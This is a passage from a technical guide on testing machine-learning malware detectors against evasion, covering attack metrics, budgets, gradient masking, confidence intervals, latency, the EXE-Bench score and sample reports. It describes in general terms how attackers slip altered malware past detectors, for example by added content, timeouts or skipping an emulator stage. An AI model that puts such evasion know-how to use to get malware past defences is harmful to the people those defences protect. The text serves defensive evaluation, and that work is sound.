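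The researchers altered feature lists to mislead a simple substitute model, then used the same lists to attack the real targets. The table gives accuracy before and after the more effective of two attacks.

| Features and source | Trained on one year: clean | Trained on one year: attacked | Trained on all earlier years: clean | Trained on all earlier years: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7% | 49.8% | 82.7% | 56.3% |
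| Static, real phones | 86.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 74.3% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Dynamic, real phones | 78.2% | 77.3% | 69.3% | 66.6% |

Models trained on one year of data lost more accuracy under attack, compared with testing on the same year, as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer gap always brought a larger loss.

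The attack removed 26 to 31 points with static features but only one to three with dynamic features, where nearly all the loss was therefore ordinary drift. Retraining on accumulated data reduced the damage only for static features, although the paper states this as a general conclusion. Models with dynamic features did worse after retraining, with or without an attack.

These were transferred attacks on feature lists, and the researchers built no working apps, so the figures do not predict how many real apps would escape detection. *REPLICANT* reports results for a stronger attacker, who could query the target. Attack success was 70.0% on malware from the training period, 78.7% on malware from a year later, 89.4% on malware from two years later and 95.4% on malware from three years later. The attackers used only malware that all the target detectors still recognised, so the rise does not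 come from files the detectors already missed because of drift.

Updating a detector can also undo its hardening. Over three years, a fixed attacker with full access to the original hardened models succeeded 0.1% of the time on average. Monthly updates with 400 ordinary apps made the models much more accurate on new malware, but raised the attacker's success to 19.4%. Adding altered apps to each update kept it at 0.6%. An attacker who adapted to the updates would probably do better, so a vendor should repeat the evasion test after every update.

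### Which files to count

Attack success rates often cover only the malicious files that a detector caught before alteration. This isolates the attack's effect, but it can make a weak detector look better than it is. Suppose a weak detector catches 40 of 100 unaltered malicious files and a strong one catches 90. An attack gets 4 of the 40 past the weak detector (10%) and 27 of the 90 past the strong one (30%). The weak detector has the lower attack success rate, yet it catches only 36 of the altered files, while the strong one catches 63.

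Li and colleagues attacked only files that every model detected, which makes the rates comparable but leaves out files that are harder to detect. The tester should also report adversarial recall over all malicious files, including those the detector missed before any attack.

The Android drift study shows how the two measures can diverge. With static features from the emulator, training on all earlier years raised accuracy under attack from 49.8% to 56.3%, but also raised the attack success rate from 22.2% to 25.6%. The success rate counts only apps that the model had classified correctly before the attack. (The published summaries do not fit together exactly. Clean accuracy of 80.7% and a success rate of 22.2% should leave at least 62.8% accuracy under attack, so they are probably not simple averages over the same tests.)

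### Checking that altered files still work

An altered file counts as a successful evasion only if it still does harm. If 40 of 100 altered files pass as clean but 10 of those no longer do harm, the attack success rate is 30%. Counting those 10 as successes would make every defence look weaker than it is and distort a comparison if some attacks break more files than others.

Many studies check only that an altered file is well formed or that it starts. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, for example, report that 87–96% of altered files passed checks on their structure, but such checks reveal little about what the programs would do. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have overestimated attack success by testing only whether Android apps install and launch. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally after its harmful part has stopped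 working. Scano, Soi and colleagues instead run the original and altered apps and compare their logs and their calls to Android's programming interfaces (APIs).

Behaviour can also vary between runs of the same program. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and altered Windows program five times in a sandbox and found that 89% of the altered ones kept their function. Some of the differences in the others may have been due to chance. Repeated runs of the original show how much variation to expect, which helps the tester avoid rejecting a working file.

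### Raising the attack budget

Testing at a single attack budget reveals little about how the classifier performs just beyond it. The tester should increase the number of changed bytes, queries or search steps in stages and plot attack success at each one. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. If measured success falls, the search is failing to find the best attack.

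In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend extending the curve of attack success against the size of the change until success reaches 100%. They also advise checking that doubling the number of search steps does not raise success further. A detector with a proven guarantee is an exception to the 100% rule. Adding content can never evade a suitable monotonic classifier, so its curve for added bytes should stay flat, and the tester needs to try changes outside the guarantee.

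The kinds of change an attacker can make matter as much as their number. *REPLICANT* hardened Android detectors using half of the available changes. Attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for those who could use all the changes. Reusing the training attack for testing would have produced only the 8.7% figure.

### Attacking the whole system

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence may rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. A cryptographic key can meet both conditions, but a hidden model design usually can't.

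The attack should target the final verdict, with every component that affects it running. For smoothing, the attack should target the result of the vote. For a gate, the tester should try both to fool the second check and to keep files from reaching it. For a pipeline, the altered file has to pass every stage. The test should also include the rules for timeouts and unreadable files, since an attacker can exploit those without fooling any model.

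The tester should run several different attacks and, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends, score each file by the attack that worked best on it. If two attacks each evade a detector on 20 of 100 files but succeed on different files, an attacker who tries both gets 40 through. Averaging the two success rates would give only 20%.

Testing with transferred files alone gives a much lower evasion rate than letting attackers query the detector. In *REPLICANT*, one Android detector differed so much from the attackers' practice models that only 4.2% of files prepared in advance evaded it. When the attackers could query that detector up to 20 times per file, 41.1% evaded it. Transfer tests are still useful, because a defence that fails one is clearly weak.

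### Defences that hide gradients

Many attacks follow a network's gradients, but some defences make those gradients useless while leaving the model just as easy to fool. Rounding features can do this, because most very small changes then have no effect and the gradient is zero. An attacker who tries larger steps can still find changes that alter the score.

Randomness can also hide gradients, because the score changes unpredictably between runs. An attacker can average the results of many runs, or replace a rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Attacks that use only scores or verdicts don't need gradients. According to Carlini and colleagues, these attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks with full access to the classifier, so if they do better, the defence is probably hiding its gradients.

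That 2019 guidance became a standard reference, but many researchers did not follow it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites 13 later defences whose robustness other researchers found to be overstated. One response was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

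Pintor and colleagues added six automatic checks for attacks that fail because of flaws in the attacks themselves. One detects an attack that finds a successful example but returns a later, unsuccessful one. The researchers found this error in four widely used software libraries. Another check removes all limits on the attack. An unlimited attacker could replace the input with a harmless one, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Passing all six checks does not rule out a better attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) makes a similar point about an older list of five warning signs, which researchers had begun to treat as sufficient proof.

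In the Android drift study, the second attack method had a success rate of zero in every setting reported. The researchers found that converting the altered features back into valid values, such as whole numbers, had removed all the changes to static features and many of the changes to dynamic ones. They therefore did not count the zeros as evidence of robustness.

AI agents can now do some of this testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research. A vendor could use such agents for a first attack on its own defence, but a failed attack would not show that the defence is secure.

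### How certain the result is

Suppose an attack evades a defended detector on 30 of 200 files, or 15%. Another 200 files would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n the number of files and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the range is 10.7% to 20.6%.

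If the same attack evades the undefended detector on 44 of the 200 files (22%), the range for that detector's evasion rate is 16.8% to 28.2%. This overlaps the defended detector's range, but both detectors were tested on the same files, so the tester can compare the results file by file. Suppose 20 files evaded both detectors, 24 evaded only the undefended one and 10 evaded only the defended one. If the detectors were equally easy to evade, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the defence helps, though its benefit could be small.

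False positive rates have the same uncertainty. Flagging 10 of 10,000 harmless files gives a measured rate of 0.1% and a range of 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 flagged out of 100,000, the range narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%.

These calculations treat the files as independent. If the 200 malicious files come from only ten families, the real uncertainty is larger, because files from one family tend to pass or fail together. The interval also applies only to the attack the tester used, and a better attack could give a result far outside it.

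### Timing the complete scan

The tester should time the defended detector from the raw file to the verdict, including any altered copies the defence makes and every model the file reaches. The undefended detector should be timed the same way on the same machine, alternating with the defended one so that heat or background programs don't slow only one of them.

The test machine should match the ones users will have. For a laptop product, this means a low-end laptop with ordinary programs open. Testers should scan files one at a time to measure latency and, if the service uses batches, in batches to measure throughput.

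Caches can make a second scan much faster than the first. The operating system keeps recently read files in memory, and the scanner may already have its model loaded. A cold test starts with neither in memory, for instance after a restart, while a warm test repeats the scan. If the product stores its verdicts, the tester should turn that feature off, or the warm test will measure only how quickly the product looks up a stored verdict.

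Harmless and malicious files need separate timing results because a pipeline often stops early on malware. Altered files also need their own timing results because attackers often make files larger. The next table gives invented times for a defended detector on a laptop.

| Files | Cache | Median | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about 1 MB | Warm | 0.06 s | 0.10 s | 0.15 s |
| Harmless, about 1 MB | Cold | 0.09 s | 0.19 s | 0.34 s |
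| Harmless, about 50 MB | Cold | 0.70 s | 1.30 s | 2.10 s |
| Malicious, about 1 MB | Cold | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 0.29 s |

The small files meet the sample budget's P99 limit of half a second. But if 2% of new files are about 50 MB, more than half of those will exceed the limit. That is over 1% of all files, so the detector fails the budget. A test on small files alone would have missed this failure.

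P99 also depends on a few slow files. With 1,000 timed files, the true P99 could plausibly lie between the 4th and the 17th slowest time, so 10,000 files would be a better minimum. The tester should also record peak memory, including graphics memory, because a defence that runs several copies at once may be fast but too large for the machine.

Files that time out must stay in the results. Suppose 985 of 1,000 files finish within 0.3 seconds and the other 15 reach the time limit. P99 is then at the time limit, but it would appear to be at most 0.3 seconds if the tester dropped those 15 files.

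### Files the scanner cannot read

Some files crash a parser or emulator, as happened often in SLIFER's tests. Windows may still be able to run them, so the tester needs a rule for counting them. Suppose a detector cannot read 50 of 1,000 malicious files, 500 of 100,000 harmless ones and 200 of 1,000 malicious files altered for evasion. Of the files it can read, it flags 855 malicious, 100 harmless and 480 altered ones.

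| Unreadable files | Unaltered malware detected | Altered malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.10% |
| Counted as clean | 85.5% | 48.0% | 0.10% |
| Counted as malicious | 90.5% | 68.0% | 0.60% |

The same model's adversarial recall varies by 20 points depending on how unreadable files are counted. Leaving them out doesn't reflect how a real product works, because a scanner has to do something with every file. Counting them as malicious gives the best detection but six times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold cannot then bring the false positive rate below 0.5%, because unreadable harmless files are flagged without ever receiving a score.

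A vendor could send unreadable files to a slower check instead. The tester would then have to include that check's errors and time in the results, and test what happens when an attacker makes many files unreadable.

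## Comparing detectors and reporting the results

A full set of tests gives a dozen or more figures for each detector, and one detector rarely leads on all of them. A buyer can combine the figures into a single score, or set limits and compare only the detectors that meet them. A single score is easier to read, but it depends on weights that the buyer may not agree with.

### How EXE-Bench scores detectors

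*EXE-Bench*, which Ponte and colleagues released in July 2026, ranks 30 static Windows malware detectors by a single score. One is a set of decision trees trained on EMBER features, and five are neural networks. The other 24 are smoothed versions of four of those networks. Each smoothed version classifies a file by taking a vote over altered copies or pieces of it. All 30 were trained on the same set of about 600,000 files, and the benchmark rates each one on four measures between 0 and 1.

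P is the F1 score on about 75,000 test files from the same period as the training data. T is the F1 score on newer programs, which the researchers sorted into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022:

T = Σ (nᵢ / N) · F1ᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of files in period i and N the total.

R measures robustness. The researchers started from 5,000 unpacked programs and attacked them in several ways, from rewriting the DOS header to adding megabytes of content from harmless software. If DR(ε) is the share of altered files that a detector still catches when the attacker may change up to ε bytes, then

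R = (1 / ε_max) ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max,

where ε_max is the largest change that any attack made to any file.

I measures speed. It is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to process a file without a graphics processor, including feature extraction. The overall score is the plain average:

S = (P + T + R + I) / 4.

The table lists the scores of eight detectors. The times in seconds come from reversing the speed formula, which gives t = −ln I, and are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

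| Detector | P | T | R | I | Seconds per file | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN, fixed-size pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, which reads programs as images | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
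| BBDNN, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| MalConv, masked copies | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| NGramConv, masked copies | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.19 |

The trees score best on the first three measures and do worse only on speed, because extracting features takes time. The eight detectors that use random copies take eight of the bottom nine places.

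Voting on pieces did better, and some versions were faster than the original networks. MalConv took about 0.01 seconds when it voted on 12 equal pieces and 0.02 seconds when it read the whole file. But it took 0.17 seconds when piece size depended on file length, which fits the slowdown Gibert and colleagues measured for that method.

### The weights inside the score

Although each measure counts for a quarter of the total, the speed formula adds its own weighting by measuring time in seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds lowers I by 0.095, which reduces the total as much as a fall in F1 from 0.99 to 0.895. Few buyers would give up that much F1 to save 0.1 seconds. If a detector that already takes three seconds took a minute instead, I would fall by only another 0.05.

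Changing the formula's unit of time would change the ranking, even though the scan times would stay the same. If the formula measured time in tenths of a second, the trees' speed score would fall from 0.87 to 0.25, and they would drop to fourth place while BBDNN took first. If it used minutes, almost every detector would have a speed score close to 1, and BBDNN with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to fourth.

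Ponte and colleagues tested how much each measure matters by leaving out one at a time. Dropping speed had the largest effect, and it too moved BBDNN with random deletion from 22nd to fourth. Dropping F1 over time moved no detector more than six places. They also tried the formula 1/(1 + t) for speed and found no meaningful change. The published scores support this, since BBDNN with random deletion would rise only to about 20th. However, that formula also uses seconds, so this check doesn't test the main choice, which is the unit of time.

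A detector's ranking also depends on how the results are averaged. The paper also lists each detector's average rank on the four measures, which puts BBDNN with random deletion joint eighth.

Equal weights also don't give the measures equal influence. On P, 26 of the 30 detectors score between 0.91 and 0.99, so it separates them much less than R, which runs from 0.01 to 0.80. This matters most for false alarms, which enter the score only through F1:

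F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious files detected, FP the number of harmless files flagged and FN the number of malicious files missed. The test set has about 40,000 malicious files and 35,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 99% of the malware and flags 1% of the harmless files has an F1 score of 0.991. If it flagged 5%, its F1 score would be 0.974 and its overall score would fall by only 0.004. In a service that scans 999,000 harmless files a day, the same change would raise the number of false alarms from 9,990 to nearly 50,000.

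The researchers set the trees and the five ordinary networks to a false positive rate of 1% but left the 24 smoothed detectors at a majority vote. F1 does account for the resulting differences in false alarms, as they reply, but the effect is very small.

T also weights periods unevenly, by the number of files in each. The last period, from January to April 2022, holds 18,864 of about 43,500 files, so it counts for 43% of the measure. Ponte and colleagues chose this weighting to stop tiny periods from distorting the result. In their example, a detector scores 0 on a period with 2 files and 0.8 on one with 100. A plain average gives 0.4 and the weighted one gives 0.78, which is fairer. But the weighting makes T mainly a measure of how well a detector performs on files four years newer than its training data, and most vendors would have retrained it long before then.

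The researchers defend the single score by pointing out that the four rankings agree moderately (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the rankings are related, but not how many seconds a point of robustness is worth to a buyer. Their interactive dashboard, where users can choose their own weights, is a better answer.

Averages also let a very good result make up for an unacceptable one, whatever the weights. In *REPLICANT*, Android detectors that received monthly updates but no hardening had an average F1 score of 49.8 out of 100 over three years, and attackers with full access succeeded 98.2% of the time. Hardened detectors without updates almost never let an altered app through, but their F1 score was only 29.5. An equally weighted average of F1 and robustness would give the hardened detectors about 65 and the updated ones about 26, although neither group was fit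 for use.

### Gaps in the tests

The robustness scores of the smoothed detectors come from an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used files prepared against other models. They accept that this may favour the smoothed detectors, but say that those detectors still rank low. The conclusion that smoothing did not perform best therefore holds, but the individual scores are still unreliable, and the 0.61 for BBDNN with random deletion is best read as an upper limit.

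BBDNN may score high partly because it reads only 100 KB of each file. The results fit this explanation, because BBDNN overtakes the trees only once the attacks have added a few megabytes. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that anyone can add further attacks to the benchmark. Until someone tests BBDNN with changes confined to the part it reads, its score of 0.79 is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about the limit.

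The benchmark also leaves out adversarial training. Ponte and colleagues give two reasons: the fastest published method needed 5.7 days for a training set half the size of theirs, and some of the attack tools are unavailable or incomplete. The second reason doesn't apply to GreedyBlock, the method from Lucas and colleagues that overwrites stretches of a file during training, because it needs no attack tool and its code is public. The first applies only in part. The quickest GreedyBlock models took under 28 hours to train on about 223,000 files, which suggests roughly 75 hours for 600,000, compared with the 146 hours Ponte and colleagues spent training MalConv on masked copies. But the best GreedyBlock model would have taken about a month, and the two teams used different hardware.

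All the training files date from 2017 or earlier. The researchers reply, correctly, that newer data, such as EMBER2024, would fit into the benchmark without changing its method. But newer data could change the ranking. The dates of the newer test programs are also uncertain, since they come from timestamps inside the files. The researchers looked for better dates on VirusTotal but found only a third of the programs there. Of those, 45% had first reached VirusTotal after the collection was complete, so their dates were no help.

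### Hard limits first, then dominance

A buyer can avoid setting most of these weights by first discarding every detector that breaks a hard limit, such as a maximum scan time, and then discarding every detector that another one dominates. One detector dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Discarding a dominated detector is safe because it can never have the best weighted average, whatever positive weights the buyer chooses.

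Suppose a buyer is choosing among five detectors from the table: the EMBER trees, BBDNN, BBDNN with fixed-size pieces, BBDNN with random deletion, and MalConv. The buyer wants a robustness score of at least 0.5 and an average scan time of at most 0.2 seconds on a laptop or 4 seconds in the cloud. These time limits are stricter than the sample budget's (half a second for 99% of files on the laptop and 8 seconds for 99.9% in the cloud) because the benchmark gives only average times, measured on files of typical size.

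| Detector | Laptop | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Kept | Kept |
| BBDNN | Kept | Dominated by the trees |
| BBDNN, fixed-size pieces | Kept, but only for being 0.01 seconds faster | Dominated by the trees |
| BBDNN, random deletion | Too slow | Dominated by the trees |
| MalConv | Not robust enough | Not robust enough |

Three detectors remain candidates on the laptop. BBDNN with fixed-size pieces is about 0.01 seconds faster than plain BBDNN but worse on every other measure. A buyer who treats differences below 0.05 seconds as ties can rule it out.

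That leaves the trees and plain BBDNN. The trees detect more on all three measures but take 0.12 seconds longer per file. If an installer creates 200 new files, scanning them one after another takes 28 seconds with the trees and 4 with BBDNN. The buyer should retest BBDNN's robustness, and then has to decide whether the trees' better detection is worth the longer wait.

A cloud buyer may not care about speed once a detector meets the limit. The trees beat the three other survivors on every measure besides speed. They are also faster than random deletion, so its rise to fourth place when speed is left out doesn't affect this choice. Speed still affects how many machines the buyer needs. At the sample budget's 60 files per second, random deletion would keep about 180 of the benchmark's machines busy and the trees about nine, if each machine handled one file at a time.

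If equal published scores count as ties, only five of the 30 detectors are not dominated by another: the trees, BBDNN, BBDNN with fixed-size pieces, MalConv and NGramConv. MalConv and NGramConv make the list because of narrow advantages, and their robustness scores are only 0.18 and 0.06, so a modest minimum robustness score would exclude them.

The method can still mislead a buyer who wants two detectors. If the trees already run on the laptop, running the same trees in the cloud will catch nothing new. A dominated detector may be a better second detector if it misses different files. *EXE-Bench* doesn't report which files each detector misses, so the buyer would have to test the pair together.

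These results can also only rule out detectors, not confirm that one meets the sample budget. The benchmark doesn't include P99 latency or memory use. Its unsmoothed detectors run at a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the budget's limit, and its smoothed ones have no fixed rate. The trees still detected almost all the malware in the original test files at a 0.1% false positive rate, but those files were from the same period as the training data.

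### Choosing a system by its constraints

In their later study of compound systems, Ponte and colleagues dropped the single score. They compared 37 versions of a pipeline called OBELISK, which checks signatures, then runs EMBER trees, then emulates the file and classifies its behaviour. In 36 versions, the trees clear a file if its probability of being malware is at most δ, block it if the probability is at least 1 − δ, and send the rest to the emulator. The other version emulates every file that neither the signatures nor the trees flag. The researchers set all 37 to a false positive rate of about 1%, plotted detection and robustness against computing time, and recommended a different version for each situation.

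| Buyer's situation | Recommended version | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness matters most and users can wait | No clearing by the trees | At least 4 seconds per file on average |
| Scans must be fast, training can be slow | δ = 0.003, models trained on all available files | At least 100 hours of training |
| Both must be fast | δ = 0.037, later models trained only on files that earlier stages leave undecided | Weak against evasion |
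| No single priority | δ = 0.003, with the same reduced training | Best at nothing |

The fastest version to train still detected about 96% of unaltered malware, so a comparison on unaltered files alone would have favoured it and missed its weakness under attack. With δ at 0.037, an attacker could avoid the emulator by lowering the trees' score far enough, and the behaviour model had been trained on too few files to stop much of the malware that did reach it.

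The researchers counted a file as evading detection if any attack available to a given attacker worked on it. In the version without clearing, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. A report should therefore state, with every robustness figure, what the attacker knew.

Two choices make the results look better than they would be in real use. The attacks targeted only the early stages of the pipeline, so the researchers describe their robustness figures as upper limits. They also left out files that failed during processing, and emulation had failed on about a fifth of the training files.

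A competition can also score the measures separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition with three tracks, one of them for drift. The drift track uses four test sets of 25,000 apps each, which avoids the problem of uneven periods. But unlike the other two tracks, it doesn't limit false positives, so its winner might not be usable at a strict threshold.

### The Robust Malware Evaluation Protocol

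*Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) proposes a list of what to report instead of a ranking. Its Robust Malware Evaluation Protocol has five parts and differs from *EXE-Bench* in several ways.

| | EXE-Bench | Robust Malware Evaluation Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | A random split, then newer programs | Newer than the training files |
| False positive rate | 1% for the six unsmoothed detectors, not fixed for the other 24 | At most 0.1% |
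| Summary of detection | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| Evasion | Files altered by increasing amounts | A separate set of evasive or packed files, if one exists |
| Use in practice | Average scan time | Checklist of speed, false alarms, updates, explanations and privacy |
| Outcome | One score and a ranking | Separate figures |

The protocol measures false alarms better than evasion. A set of evasive files, such as the 6,315 in EMBER2024 that antivirus products initially missed, shows how well a classifier detects malware that fooled other products. Nobody altered those files to fool the classifier under test, so testing on them can't replace attacking it directly.

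The worked example also shows how easily figures get mixed up. Huynh and colleagues apply the protocol to EMBER2024 and write that the standard classifier has a much lower true positive rate on the evasive files. Elsewhere they describe a sharp drop and give the figures "55–65%". Joyce and colleagues' published results for those files, 0.57 for all file types and 0.64 for a classifier trained on Windows programs, are areas under the precision-recall curve, not detection rates. This measure also depends on the proportion of malicious files, so a report that uses it should state that proportion. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on the ordinary test set, where half the files are malicious, and about 0.02 on the evasive set.

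Huynh and colleagues conclude that EMBER2024 meets all five parts of the protocol as published. But the fifth part requires latency, an acceptable number of false alarms and an update schedule. These depend on the product and its users, so a dataset like EMBER2024 can't supply them.

Their example of a latency target, under 10 milliseconds per file, would exclude both the trees, which take 140 milliseconds on the *EXE-Bench* machine, and BBDNN, which takes about 20. A user opening a single file would notice neither delay, so a buyer should set limits based on the intended use.

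### A filled-in report

A useful report gives enough detail for a buyer to apply limits the tester didn't think of. For robustness, this means giving a separate result for each attack and each budget. Lucas and colleagues' results table is a good model. Against their best GreedyBlock network, appending content succeeded on 8% of files when the attacker could enlarge a file by up to 1%, on 15% at up to 3%, and on 17% at up to 5%. The table also gives detection at 0.1% false positives and training time, but not scan times or results on newer malware.

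Li and colleagues found that training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, a failure that an average over attacks would hide. They describe robustness as a property of the model and the threat together.

The next table compares a hypothetical detector before and after adversarial training. The detector is a tree-based model that uses EMBER features and runs on a low-end laptop. The training files date from before April, the calibration files from April, and the test files from May and June, with labels checked in September. The adversarial results cover 1,000 malicious files, including those the detector missed before alteration. The attacker knows the defence and may make up to 500 queries per file. Unreadable files and timeouts count as clean. The limits come from the sample budget.

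| Measure | Undefended | Hardened | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless files flagged, out of 200,000 | 190 (0.095%) | 196 (0.098%) | 0.1% |
| Unaltered malware detected | 88% | 86% | – |
| Adversarial recall, 10 KB added | 79% | 84% | – |
| Adversarial recall, 100 KB added | 66% | 81% | – |
| Adversarial recall, 1 MB added | 52% | 77% | – |
| Adversarial recall, code rewritten | 61% | 62% | – |
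| Adversarial recall, best attack on each file | 44% | 58% | – |
| P99 latency, harmless files, cold | 0.31 s | 0.31 s | 0.5 s |
| P99 latency, altered files, cold | 0.46 s | 0.46 s | 0.5 s |
| Peak memory | 140 MB | 140 MB | 200 MB |
| Computing time per monthly update | 5 hours | 90 hours | – |
| Computing time to repeat the evasion tests | 40 hours | 40 hours | – |
| Unaltered malware detected after three months without updates | 81% | 80% | – |
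| Adversarial recall after the next update, best attack | 43% | 55% | – |
| Old detections lost in that update | 1.0% | 2.5% | – |
| Unreadable files, harmless | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| Unreadable files, altered malware | 4% | 4% | – |
| Timeouts, all files | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |

The hardened detector meets every limit, but its actual false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.085% and 0.113%, so a cautious buyer would ask for a slightly stricter threshold.

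*More Is Never Less* (2026) reports attack success only on malware detected before alteration, counts the rest under F1, and gives the two measures separately over 30 months. A reader can convert such a success rate to adversarial recall over all malicious files if those missed before alteration are still missed afterwards:

adversarial recall = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate).

By that convention, the best attack succeeds on 50% of the files the undefended detector catches and 33% of those the hardened one catches. *More Is Never Less* also tests what happens when altered files enter the monthly training data. That test would be a useful extra row in the results table for any detector that learns from its users' files.

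Hardening raises detection by 14 points against the best attack but lowers it by 2 points on unaltered malware. It therefore detects more malware overall only if more than one in eight malicious files has been altered by an attacker as capable as the one in the test. The vendor also needs 85 more hours of computing each month.

Nearly all the gain from hardening is against added content. Recall on files with rewritten code rises by only one point, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 files. A vendor that published only the result for 1 MB of added content could truthfully claim a 25-point improvement, and a buyer could not tell that attackers who rewrite code still evade detection about as often as before.
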